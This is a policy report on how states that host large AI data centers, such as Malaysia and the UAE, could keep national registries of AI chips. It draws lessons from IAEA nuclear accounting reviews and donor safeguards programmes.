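# Building the capacity to account for AI chips in states that host large data centers but lack strong regulators

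## National registries of AI chips and the states that would have to run them

A compute registry is a government record of the advanced AI chips in a country, covering each chip's type, holder and location, and every change to these. The chips are specialised processors, most of them designed by the US company Nvidia, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI systems. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Many now go to third countries, where data centers serve American, Chinese and local customers. The US government wants these host states (the countries where the data centers are located) to tell it whether the chips that arrived are still there and who holds them, but some cannot. Malaysia's trade minister conceded at the start of December 2026 that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's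 *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

A registry entry would begin when a chip clears customs. It would give the chip's model, serial number, owner, operator (the company that runs the data center) and site, down to the hall or rack if officials are to inspect it in person. Owner and operator need separate columns, since a company can own servers and rent the building they sit in. The entry would then record any sale, move to another building, theft or return to the manufacturer for repair, and finally the chip's retirement, with some proof that it was destroyed rather than resold.

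### Who has proposed one

The first detailed proposals for AI chip registries date from 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. The check would involve inspecting a random sample of each company's chips, which requires a list to sample from. The paper therefore proposed a "chip owner directory". Each chip would get a unique ID at the factory, and each holder in the supply chain would be responsible for it. The directory would record the final owner and be updated when chips were resold or damaged. An international consortium of governments would probably have to do the monitoring.

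A few months later *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, made a narrower case, focused on smuggling. It argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. It therefore recommended that BIS collect ownership data, require reports when chips are resold, destroyed or lost, and inspect a small random sample.

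Later papers mostly fill in the design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. It argues that making untraced "ghost chips" would be difficult, because hardly anyone could build a factory that produces chips near the state of the art. It also raises concerns about owners' privacy, which shrink if the registry covers only certain chips or large volumes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would track each chip from fabrication to data center to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record the declared end use, and have national customs agencies check shipments against the registry and seize undeclared hardware. In favor of counting chips rather than looking for data centers, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms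 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the supply chain for chips is narrow, whereas a covert data center may be hard to detect and many small sites can increasingly work together as one large one.

Most of these schemes place the registry in Washington or with an international body, which creates a legal difficulty. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registration rule, thought registering domestic sales would be easy because two or three American vendors sell nearly all the chips. But it found no precedent for requiring a foreign company to report the chips it sells to another foreign company. The United States could extend its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with US technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, but allies would object. Avellar and Grunewald (2026),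 who consider enforcement in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, similarly conclude that tracking chips through foreign owners may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad.

A host state is much better placed because companies on its territory answer to its courts and its customs officers can open the crates. CNAS partly recognized this in 2023, when it urged Washington to encourage nine Asian and Gulf governments, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Thailand, to check end users themselves. It did not suggest that they keep registries.

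The most awkward objection to a registry is that it may miss chips already sold. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats a registry as a strong defence against training runs spread over many hidden sites, since such runs need more hardware in total, but concedes that newer methods let an evader supplement registered chips with old unregistered ones. This is probably less of a problem for a country whose data center boom is only a few years old, because most of its chips arrived recently and the import papers should still exist.

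### How states account for nuclear material

Governments have kept broadly similar registries of uranium and plutonium for decades, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip registry as analogous to these. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement obliges the state to set up a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), which consists of the laws, staff and records it uses to track its nuclear material. A safeguards authority, usually part of the national nuclear regulator, runs the system, and the operators of reactors and fuel plants do the daily bookkeeping.

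The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes how states account for nuclear material. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones in which an operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Most facilities form a single area. The state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It then reports each change, such as material entering or leaving an area. Moving material within an area needs no report. The same rule would suit data centers, because technicians could move servers between racks without reporting it.

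The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, counting or measuring what is actually there, and compares it with the book inventory. The state sends the result to the IAEA, whose inspectors test it with their own measurements. Under the standard agreement, the inspectors verify the findings of the state's system of accounting and control (SSAC) but do not do the state's accounting for it, so a weak SSAC leaves them with little to check. This is one reason the agency offers advisory missions (ISSAS) and a longer programme of tailored help (COMPASS). Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* describes both.

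The arithmetic underneath is that of any warehouse:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements = book inventory

book inventory − physical inventory = amount to explain

Take an imaginary data center that starts a quarter with 35,000 chips. It receives 10,000 more, and 400 leave, some of them shipped to another site and the rest retired:

35,000 + 10,000 − 400 = 44,600

The staff then count 44,350 chips. That leaves 250 to explain, a little over half a percent of the stock. At the $40,000 a chip that CNAS assumed in 2023, those 250 are worth about $10 million.

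Nuclear accountants call the gap "material unaccounted for". The IAEA handbook treats it as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion (the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, place or purpose), not as proof that diversion occurred. The 250 chips may have an innocent explanation. A crate could be on the invoice but still in a customs shed, or technicians could have removed dead boards without logging them. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in hard use. For 35,000 chips, that is roughly 440 failures a quarter, and each replacement changes a serial number, so poor record-keeping alone could explain the gap.

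The total can also understate the discrepancy. If 310 chips on the books are missing and the hall contains 60 that the books do not list, the difference is still 250. Only comparing the two lists by serial number reveals the unlisted chips.

### Where chips differ from uranium

That comparison is possible because chips can be counted individually. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, and operators of plants that process it expect some discrepancy at every stocktaking because scales are imperfect and residue sticks in pipes. Under IAEA guidance, the difference should be zero at facilities that handle only countable items. Data centers are similar, so an operator can't blame measurement error if 250 chips are missing, and an investigator can ask about those specific chips.

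Inspectors usually read a chip's serial number off a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald recount the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly staged an inspection using non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real machines had gone to China. A nuclear inspector can measure the uranium itself. The nearest equivalent for chips is to check that the machine works and look for signs that its label has been tampered with, which takes longer than reading labels and requires someone who knows servers. Chips also don't give off radiation that a detector at a port could pick up.

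Nobody can use plutonium from another continent, but a company in Shanghai can rent and use chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that Chinese companies turned to leased computing power in Southeast Asia after they lost direct access to advanced chips, and that Washington is now moving to close this route. A chip rented out in this way passes every inventory, because it is still in its recorded location and still belongs to its recorded owner. If the host state wants to know who uses the chips, its registry also needs the results of know-your-customer checks, in which an operator establishes who its customer is and who owns that customer.

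AI chips also become outdated far faster than plutonium-239 decays. The isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while chip performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, by the estimate CNAS used. Shavit expected older chips to matter gradually less, so record keepers can eventually drop old models from the list. But a government that spends five years drafting a law and procuring a database will open its registry two or three generations of chips late.

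### What capacity consists of

A government that "lacks capacity" to run a registry may lack any of five things: legal power, data, skilled people, money or access to sites. Each gap has a different remedy. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) covers much the same topics for nuclear authorities.

Legal power is the right to demand reports, to inspect and to punish false statements. No treaty requires states to keep a chip registry, so this power has to come from domestic law, though not all of it needs a new statute. The IAEA guide notes that states usually put the detail into regulations and licence conditions, which are easier to amend. A government that wants to move quickly could attach reporting duties to a permit that data centers already need. To make the authority independent, the guide recommends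 separating it from the organisations it regulates. It cites a state that moved its safeguards authority out of the ministry of trade and energy because of that ministry's connection with the nuclear industry.

A host state needs data it can check against what operators report. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. BIS has some of this information in licence applications and export filings, but those show what has been shipped over the years, not what is in a data center now. Data centers with US Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For all others, the host state has to combine customs entries, vendors' shipment lists and operators' asset records.

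The skilled people needed are bookkeepers, database staff, customs officers, engineers who can tell a working server from a dummy, and investigators who can trace a shell company to its owner. All of them could earn more working for the operators. Funding has to cover their salaries every year, long after the database launches. Inspectors also need to be able to enter sites at short notice, with permission to open racks. A government may have the legal right to inspect but still find it hard to exercise that right at a site that a foreign hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon) or the country's own army considers sensitive.

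### The main hubs

Host states publish their data center capacity in megawatts and seldom in chips. A current top-end chip draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of server, network and cooling power, so 100 megawatts can power about 50,000 chips.

The main project in the **United Arab Emirates** is a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first part, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, was due to have 200 megawatts running during 2026, enough for perhaps 100,000 chips. The federal Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation, which handles controls on sensitive goods, seems the most plausible agency to run a registry. The country can afford one, and the data should be fairly easy to collect because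 a few companies will hold most of the chips.

The main weakness is a lack of independence. The AI company G42 leads the project, and the country's national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls G42, so a mid-level official would need courage to question its chip count. Access may also get harder. Planners began to revise the campus after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026, and The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that it will now probably become a network of sites across the Emirates. Some sites may be underground, and officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's.

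**Saudi Arabia's** large data centers are mostly still planned. Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, as the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Communications, Space and Technology Commission already regulates cloud and data center services, so it has some legal authority to build on and would be the natural agency to keep a registry. As in the Emirates, the regulator would have the difficult task of supervising a company that in effect belongs to the state. Some Saudi officials have recent practice in this kind of accounting because the country was one of seven in the COMPASS pilot, but they work on nuclear material, in a different agency.

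**Malaysia** was in the same pilot, and its position is nearly the reverse of the Gulf's. It has many operators and fairly open ministries, but little law or data. Mustaffa gives the minister's figures of 117 data centers with a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) calls the 117 "approved data centre projects", so the megawatts are an upper limit on what might eventually operate. One industry source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built.

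The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) would most likely keep a Malaysian registry, together with customs. In November 2026 the two were already trying to trace whether chips imported by two companies had later left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). They still lack the legal power to keep a registry. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported the same month that the government was only considering a law to monitor data centers and their chips. MITI also has the kind of conflict of interest that led to the safeguards authority being moved in the IAEA's example. Its main job is to attract investment, and data centers and cloud computing brought in 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. MITI's investment agency can at least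 contact every operator, and in November it told them to stop serving companies on the US blacklist.

**Indonesia**, **Thailand** and **Brazil** are smaller hubs. In 2025 each country's data centers drew hundreds of megawatts in total, probably mostly for ordinary cloud services.

Indonesia's communications ministry already requires online service providers to register and could extend that requirement to chips, but the country has long lacked a comprehensive law on exports of sensitive technology, so it would first need the legal power. Thailand has such a law, administered by its Department of Foreign Trade, while its Board of Investment holds the files on data center projects. A Thai registry would require the two agencies to share data. The issue is already a practical one in Thailand, because the companies that the United States blacklisted in November 2026 included affiliates there.

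Of the three states, Brazil may have the best existing systems to build on. Sellers of goods there must issue electronic invoices that go to the tax authorities, and the federal revenue service also runs customs, so one agency can already see both imports and many later sales. Brazil has also had a joint nuclear accounting agency with Argentina since 1991, whose inspectors check each country's records. It would need a law requiring chip serial numbers on the invoices, and the right to enter data centers and check the installed chips against them.

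## How the IAEA reviews and strengthens weak national accounting systems

The IAEA has already helped Malaysia and Saudi Arabia with their national inventories of nuclear material. It has spent more than twenty years trying to repair national accounting systems that work badly, mainly through two programmes. In an ISSAS mission, a small team of experts visits a country for about a week and writes a confidential report on its accounting system. COMPASS provides practical help over about two years, such as legal review of draft regulations, courses for inspectors and sometimes computers or instruments. A government has to ask for either one.

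### How many national systems fall short

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), about a quarter of all states had no safeguards authority, or no contact person who answered the agency. Another quarter had an authority that did not respond satisfactorily to requests. The agency acknowledged that the problem had eased only modestly over the previous few years. It wrote the report for member governments, and its board normally releases only a summary, but a blog on arms control law later posted the report. When the full version for 2012 leaked, the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, observed that most commentators focused on the section about difficulties.

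Some of the weak authorities lacked legal power, money or technical skill, and some were not independent of the operators they supervised. Some sent the IAEA inaccurate data because they did not monitor operators' bookkeeping closely enough. By March 2019, 12 states still owed the IAEA 36 inventory lists and balance reports for the previous year, down from 14 states and 46 reports a year earlier. But the number of states that sent more than a fifth of their accounting reports over 40 days late rose from 15 to 18. Inspectors also had trouble getting visas for about one state in ten, and more than 10 percent of the agency's equipment shipments had problems at customs.

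Many of these states probably hold almost no nuclear material, so the proportions exaggerate the danger. These figures are still discouraging for anyone planning a chip registry, because nearly all of these governments had signed an agreement requiring them to keep accounts, and the IAEA had been offering them training for decades.

### An ISSAS mission from request to follow-up

The IAEA set up ISSAS in 2004 and had carried out 24 missions in 23 countries by October 2021, or between one and two a year. Guidelines the IAEA revised that month describe how a mission runs (IAEA, 2021).

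An IAEA review mission begins with a request from the government, ideally a year ahead. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, even one with no significant nuclear activities. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department has to approve the mission. The agency, the host state, or both may pay for it.

Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and a coordinator usually spend two or three days at the national authority's headquarters to settle the scope, the sites to visit and the information that must stay confidential. The authority then assesses itself. For each area under review, it writes a few pages on how it meets the IAEA's conditions, what gaps remain and what it is doing about each one, including the staff and money it has committed. The team receives this at least two months before it arrives. Bangladesh was the first country to go through the self-assessment,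 in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting*. This step may be the most useful part of the exercise, because officials have to write down who is responsible for what, perhaps for the first time.

The team has four to seven members, typically including a lawyer, experts from outside the IAEA and a safeguards inspector who does not normally cover the host country. Excluding the country's usual inspectors makes sense because an official may admit a weakness to an adviser but hide it from someone who will later inspect the country's reactor. For the same reason, the team's report does not attribute views to individuals.

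The visit takes three to seven working days, or 12 to 49 person-days. The team reads laws and procedures, interviews staff and goes to nuclear sites to see how people keep records in practice. The host government chooses the sites, so it can show the team its best ones.

The IAEA divides the national part of the review into six areas. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent of each for chips.

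| Area | What the ISSAS team looks at | What a chip review would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Whether the authority can issue binding rules, enter nuclear sites at any time and punish breaches, and whether it is separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy | Whether the registry office has such powers over data centers, and whether its ministry also courts data center investors |
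| Accounting and reporting | Rules for records, stocktaking and differences between what a shipper sent and what the receiver got | Records by serial number, stocktaking, and comparison of vendors' shipment lists with deliveries |
| Exports and imports | Which agency licenses transfers, and how it works with the safeguards authority | Whether customs passes chip imports and re-exports to the registry |
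| Information system | Whether the authority's records show the type, amount and location of all nuclear material and who is responsible for it | The same, for chips |
| Inspections | How the authority plans inspections, follows up findings and enforces the rules | Whether inspectors can open racks and test machines, and what happens after a bad count |
| Staff and training | How the country trains accounting staff at the authority and at nuclear sites | How it trains registry staff and the people who keep operators' asset records |

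The guidelines include dozens of sample questions, such as whether the authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. Malaysian officials responsible for data centers would find it uncomfortable to answer the same question about their own budget.

The team gives the country recommendations and suggestions rather than a grade. A recommendation must be based on one of the IAEA's main reference documents, such as the country's safeguards agreement or the agency's published guidance, while a suggestion can be based on the reviewers' own experience. The team also lists good practices, which are things the country does so well that others should copy them.

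The national authority gets a draft about a month after the visit and has another month to comment. It can correct facts but cannot negotiate the recommendations. The IAEA sends the final report within three months of the visit and gives it only to the authorities concerned, the contributors and relevant agency staff. The host decides whether anyone else sees it. *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a note from the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, describes the report as leverage over national decision makers. Even if the report is confidential, a regulator whose finance ministry has refused it new posts can point to the IAEA's recommendation to create them.

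The report also contains an action plan, with targets and due dates that the state has agreed to. The IAEA's training section tracks the plan, and the guidelines encourage a yearly progress check. A state can ask for a follow-up mission, typically two to four years after the first, so the process takes three to five years from the original request to the follow-up.

No host government appears to have published its ISSAS recommendations. The IAEA is more open about its safety reviews. After a 2025 review of Malaysia's research reactor, the IAEA (2025) announced that the reactor's safety committee needed to become more effective and that refurbishment needed better management. Those weaknesses are probably at least as embarrassing as poor accounting records, so the IAEA could probably publish the main ISSAS findings too.

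The work that follows a mission offers some clues to what the reviewers found. After Ghana's mission in mid-2024, IAEA lawyers held a briefing for a joint review of the country's nuclear law and safeguards regulations, and Ghanaian staff had online consultations about writing procedures. Bangladesh received a joint review of its regulations, a course in nuclear material accounting for its regulator and a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant. The reviewers probably found that Ghana was missing procedures and that Bangladesh's inspectors needed more practice.

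### COMPASS

By 2020 the IAEA thought many states needed longer and more individual help than its courses provided. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, launched COMPASS that September to provide it. HSToday's *IAEA launches new initiative to strengthen accounting and control of nuclear material* listed Guatemala, Malaysia, Rwanda, Turkey and Uzbekistan among the pilot countries. Saudi Arabia and Jordan brought the number to seven.

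Each country first worked out with the IAEA what it lacked. The two sides then put together a package that could include training, legal support, safeguards equipment, computers and software (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2021, *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)*). The package could also include meetings with senior officials elsewhere in the government, who may never have heard of safeguards. A work plan set out the activities, timetable and expected results.

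Much of the expertise came from other countries. *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)*, by the same IAEA staff (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022), describes how the agency matched each recipient's needs with what partner governments could offer. Experts from those governments helped draft procedures and develop national training programmes. The contributions were often modest. By September 2022, for example, the Czech nuclear regulator had provided four webinars, three technical visits to the Czech Republic and one expert visit to a pilot country.

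The pilot ended in March 2023, after 96 activities, or about 14 per country. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* credits it with new "laws, regulations and/or procedures" across the seven states. That wording covers anything from an act of parliament to a new form for reporting shipments.

Any state with a safeguards agreement can now apply. The IAEA selected Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana for the round that began in January 2024, and it now bases each country's work plan on an ISSAS mission. The agency and the country choose priorities from the six areas in the table, and the agency looks for up to three partner governments with suitable experience. Staff check progress against performance indicators every quarter.

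The round started slowly. Bolivia did not complete its ISSAS mission until March 2025, 14 months in. The IAEA counted 16 activities across the four countries in 2024, but these included kick-off events, a briefing and a preparatory meeting. Activity increased somewhat afterwards. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records 20 activities in the year to June 2025, including two joint reviews of regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection.

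COMPASS depends on voluntary contributions, even though the IAEA has made it part of its regular services. By the end of the first year, 18 governments and the European Commission were partners, and nine governments had given money, including the United States, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The IAEA's progress brief doesn't give the sums, and it ends with an appeal for more contributions. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification*, the regular budget pays for core safeguards tasks such as inspections, but developing new safeguards capabilities also depends heavily on outside support. A state that receives help from COMPASS therefore cannot be sure that the programme will still have money when the state needs help again.

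Eleven countries have gone through COMPASS or are in it now. The rest have to rely on the IAEA's guidance and ordinary courses. In the year to June 2025, the agency trained more than 358 people from 147 states, or two to three per state, at over 20 events. About 14,800 people have registered on its online learning platform. It also runs a nine-month traineeship for young professionals, which took eight people in 2024, one of them from Thailand. The IAEA's own new inspectors take a six-month introductory course, so sending two officials on a short course is only a first step toward building a national inspectorate.

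### What Malaysia received and changed

The best description of the help to Malaysia is a statement in the IAEA's *COMPASS* by Nurul Hafiza Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at the country's Department of Atomic Energy, who called the programme a "game changer". Over two years, it helped the department find gaps in its safeguards work, review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training. The statement contains no numbers, so it is unclear how many people the training reached.

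In 2025 Malaysia's parliament amended the atomic energy act for the first time in 41 years, according to The Sun's *Malaysia updates atomic energy law after 41 years for nuclear readiness*. The amendment was officially published on November 28, and part of it took effect on December 1, according to Bernama's *Act A1779 Gazetted, Atomic Energy Regulatory Scope Expanded* (2025). It extends the act to cover safeguards as well as safety and security. Nuclear Engineering International's *Malaysia tightens nuclear law* reports that it requires accounting and control systems for nuclear material and provides for IAEA inspections and reporting. The provisions on permits, financial guarantees and settlements for minor offences would take effect only after officials had drafted the regulations, according to the ministry's statement in Media Selangor's *Mosti* (2025).

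COMPASS probably helped officials see what the old act lacked, but there is little basis for crediting it with the new one. The pilot had ended two years and eight months earlier, and the science minister gave other reasons for the act, mainly that Malaysia had to prepare for a possible decision to use nuclear power after 2030 and needed domestic legislation before it could join further international agreements. Training cannot replace political decisions of this kind. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks governments' nuclear disarmament policies, has urged Malaysia to bring into force its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites and information.

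For a chip registry, the licence conditions are the most encouraging part of Malaysia's experience, because the Department of Atomic Energy developed them during the two-year pilot, well before parliament acted. The trade ministry, MITI, could develop similar conditions for data center permits if an existing act allows it. It could also borrow a few of the department's staff, who know how to write a reporting form and how to respond when a count does not match the records. However, they have little experience working at scale, since Malaysia has only one nuclear research reactor, compared with 117 approved data center projects.

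### What Saudi Arabia received and changed

Much less is public about Saudi Arabia. The IAEA describes the help to the seven pilot countries as a group, without specifying which training or equipment went to Riyadh. In June 2023 Grossi presented a certificate of appreciation to a representative of the Saudi nuclear regulator, according to Arab News' *IAEA recognizes Saudi Arabia's role in Compass nuclear initiative* (2023). Arab News and the Saudi Gazette both stressed that the kingdom was among the first six countries in the programme. The certificate was given for taking part and is not evidence that the kingdom's accounts had improved.

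Between July 2024 and June 2025, Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol, an arrangement that suspends most of the accounting rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. The kingdom had the original 1974 version, under which a state does not have to send the IAEA an initial list of its material and the agency cannot exercise its right to verify what is there. The IAEA now considers that version so unsatisfactory that it no longer draws any conclusion about the states that still have it. So during the COMPASS pilot, Saudi officials were preparing for accounts that they did not yet have to submit in full.

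COMPASS probably did not bring about the change. The IAEA's board had wanted states to amend or abandon the old protocols since 2005, and the revised version is not available to a country with an existing or planned nuclear facility. Saudi Arabia's nuclear ambitions would probably have forced it to accept the full rules anyway. COMPASS may have made this easier by giving the regulator some trained staff beforehand.

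By the end of 2024 Saudi Arabia had also become a donor to COMPASS, soon after receiving the programme's help. It had evidently lacked experience rather than money, and the same is likely to be true when it starts counting chips.

### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly all public information about COMPASS's results comes from the IAEA, which needs donors, or from officials whose countries received free help. Neither has much reason to report failures. The number of activities measures only how busy the programme was, and it counts a webinar the same as a mock inspection.

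Punctual and accurate reports from the countries themselves would be better evidence. The IAEA has the data to compare the eleven COMPASS countries before and after the help, and with similar countries that received none. Its yearly implementation reports include tables for individual states, and its staff use a recently modernised questionnaire to assess how well national systems perform. The IAEA plans a final report on the current round and a long-term evaluation of its effects, but the quarterly results go to a director inside the agency. The leaked figures for 2018 predate the programme, so they cannot show whether it worked.

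They are also weak evidence against ISSAS, because the agency had reviewed only about twenty countries by then, too few to have much effect worldwide even if every mission had succeeded.

Both programmes also attract willing governments. A country with nobody to answer the IAEA's letters is unlikely to formally request a mission and then spend months on a self-assessment. Some of the progress in COMPASS countries would presumably have happened without the programme, because their governments had already decided to take safeguards more seriously. COMPASS probably helps such governments write rules and train people sooner, but it is unknown whether their accounting records have become more accurate.

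### What would carry over to chips

The review itself would be fairly easy to copy. It needs a handful of experts, a questionnaire and a week in the country, and the self-assessment takes little more than officials' time. It would also be simpler for chips, because two of the twelve accounting topics in the IAEA guidelines cover only measurement and its errors. Reviewers of a chip registry could drop both, since chips are counted rather than measured. Comparing what the shipper sent with what the receiver got would matter more, since chips can disappear between the airport and the data center.

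A review measures a country against an agreed standard, and none exists for chips, so by the IAEA's definitions, experts who examined a chip registry today could make suggestions but not recommendations. Someone would have to write the standard first. The IAEA's 2018 guide for safeguards authorities contains a model regulation that states can adapt, and a chip version could be quite short. It would define which chips count, when operators must report, who may enter a data center and what happens to a company that lies. It would not require a treaty. A few host states could draft it together, or a research institute could draft it for them. Malaysia would benefit most if the text appeared before it finished its own law.

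Finding experienced reviewers of chip accounting would be harder. COMPASS can send a Ghanaian official to see how the Czechs keep nuclear accounts, because they have done it for decades. No government has comparable experience with a national chip registry. The first teams would have to combine people who have done parts of the job, such as customs auditors, nuclear accountants and the managers who track hardware for large cloud companies. Those managers should not review a country where their employer has a data center.

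The most serious gap in chip accounting is that no treaty requires states to report. A state with a safeguards agreement has to report to the IAEA every year, and the agency notices when a report does not arrive. That gives a finance minister some reason to keep paying the staff after the foreign experts leave. A chip registry that nobody outside the ministry reads could be out of date within a year. American export terms might create a similar obligation, but Washington can change them at any time, and a host state might then decide that the registry is no longer worth maintaining.

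AI chips also have no standing agency to track action plans, as an office at the IAEA does for nuclear material. A consultancy could provide the visiting team, but someone would have to follow up a year later and ask, for example, why the ministry still has no inspectors. A group of host states could set up a small secretariat to do this. It should be funded by fixed dues so that it doesn't have to keep asking for donations, as COMPASS does.

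A similar review for chips would also have to be less confidential. Governments admit their weaknesses to an ISSAS team partly because the report stays private. Other countries can accept that secrecy because IAEA inspectors separately check the nuclear material. No neutral body inspects chips, so a secret review would leave the United States as unsure as before about where they are. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the main recommendations and their due dates but keep details such as the layout of data halls private. The IAEA already publishes the main findings of some safety reviews.

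ISSAS allows a year for preparation and up to four years before a follow-up mission, which is too slow for chips because they become outdated quickly. A country where a few companies hold most of the chips could probably finish its self-assessment in two months and receive the team a month later. The follow-up should come after one year, because by the third year many of the country's chips may be models that did not exist when the team first visited.

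## What donor governments' nuclear safeguards programmes achieved

Governments also help each other with nuclear accounting directly, outside the IAEA's programmes. The United States has helped Thailand since 1997 and Malaysia since 2010, and the United Arab Emirates was listed as a partner by 2014. These programmes are old enough that they should show whether outside help lasts. Auditors in the United States and the European Union have reviewed several of them or similar ones, and mostly found plenty of activity but little evidence of its effects.

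### What the donors pay for

The main American programme is the International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs it with experts from the national laboratories. INSEP offers courses, technical advice, reviews of draft laws, tools and equipment, according to NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program* (2018). Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, lets foreign officials practise with safeguards instruments and teaches them what to expect from an IAEA inspection.

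INSEP cost $14.1 million in fiscal year 2022 and had dealt with more than 100 countries over about four years, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 2018 NNSA counted just over 40 partner countries and organisations, so the larger figure probably includes countries that only sent someone to a workshop or a webinar. If NNSA split the 2022 budget evenly among 100 countries, each would get about $140,000, which is unlikely to keep one American specialist there full time. NNSA spent about two and a half times as much on developing safeguards technology that fiscal year as it did on INSEP.

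*International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP) Overview*, a 2014 presentation by the programme's director, Purvis, lists 25 partner countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kuwait, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. The work varies by country. In Vietnam, INSEP had started a pilot project to improve the regulator's information system for safeguards, which is about as close as any of this work comes to building a chip registry.

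The European Union spends more, but mainly on work other than safeguards. Its help began in 1991, after the Chernobyl accident and the collapse of the Soviet Union, and went first to reactor safety. The European Court of Auditors (2026) puts grants for nuclear safety cooperation at roughly €300 million in each of the last two seven-year budgets. Safeguards are one of three aims, alongside safety and radioactive waste. Only one of the 28 projects planned for 2014 to 2016 was labelled "safeguards", according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2017), although others may have included some safeguards work. Ukraine was by far the biggest recipient.

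Japan and South Korea provide training through national centers. Japan's is the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN), part of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. In July 2014 it began working with NNSA on courses about domestic inspections, which a country's own officials carry out. South Korea's academy held its first international safeguards course in June 2014, for 30 people from 12 countries, with NNSA experts among the lecturers.

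The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network (APSN) links the region's safeguards authorities but has no comparable aid budget. Its members share experience and hold workshops with donors. For instance, NNSA and Malaysia's nuclear regulator hosted a workshop in Kuala Lumpur with participants from 13 Asian countries, including Laos, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

Seconded experts mostly go to the IAEA rather than to weak national authorities. In 2022, donors' money paid for 35 such experts and 24 junior officers in the agency's safeguards department. *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, published by the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory, describes more than £5 million of British help over three years, which also went mainly to the agency's own work. This included analysis of inspectors' samples by accredited laboratories, courses for IAEA staff and some money for COMPASS.

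### What the auditors could and could not measure

A donor's outputs are what it delivers, such as courses, draft regulations and instruments. Outcomes are changes in how the recipient does its job. For example, the country sends correct reports on time, the people who took the course still work for the regulator three years later, and the finance ministry has taken over the cost of the database.

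Karyn Durbin of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) describes its International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP) as "much more than a training program" (Durbin, in *Innovations in DOE/NNSA's International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*). NNSA's 2018 brochure lists correct, complete and timely declarations among INSEP's goals, along with adequate expertise and resources.

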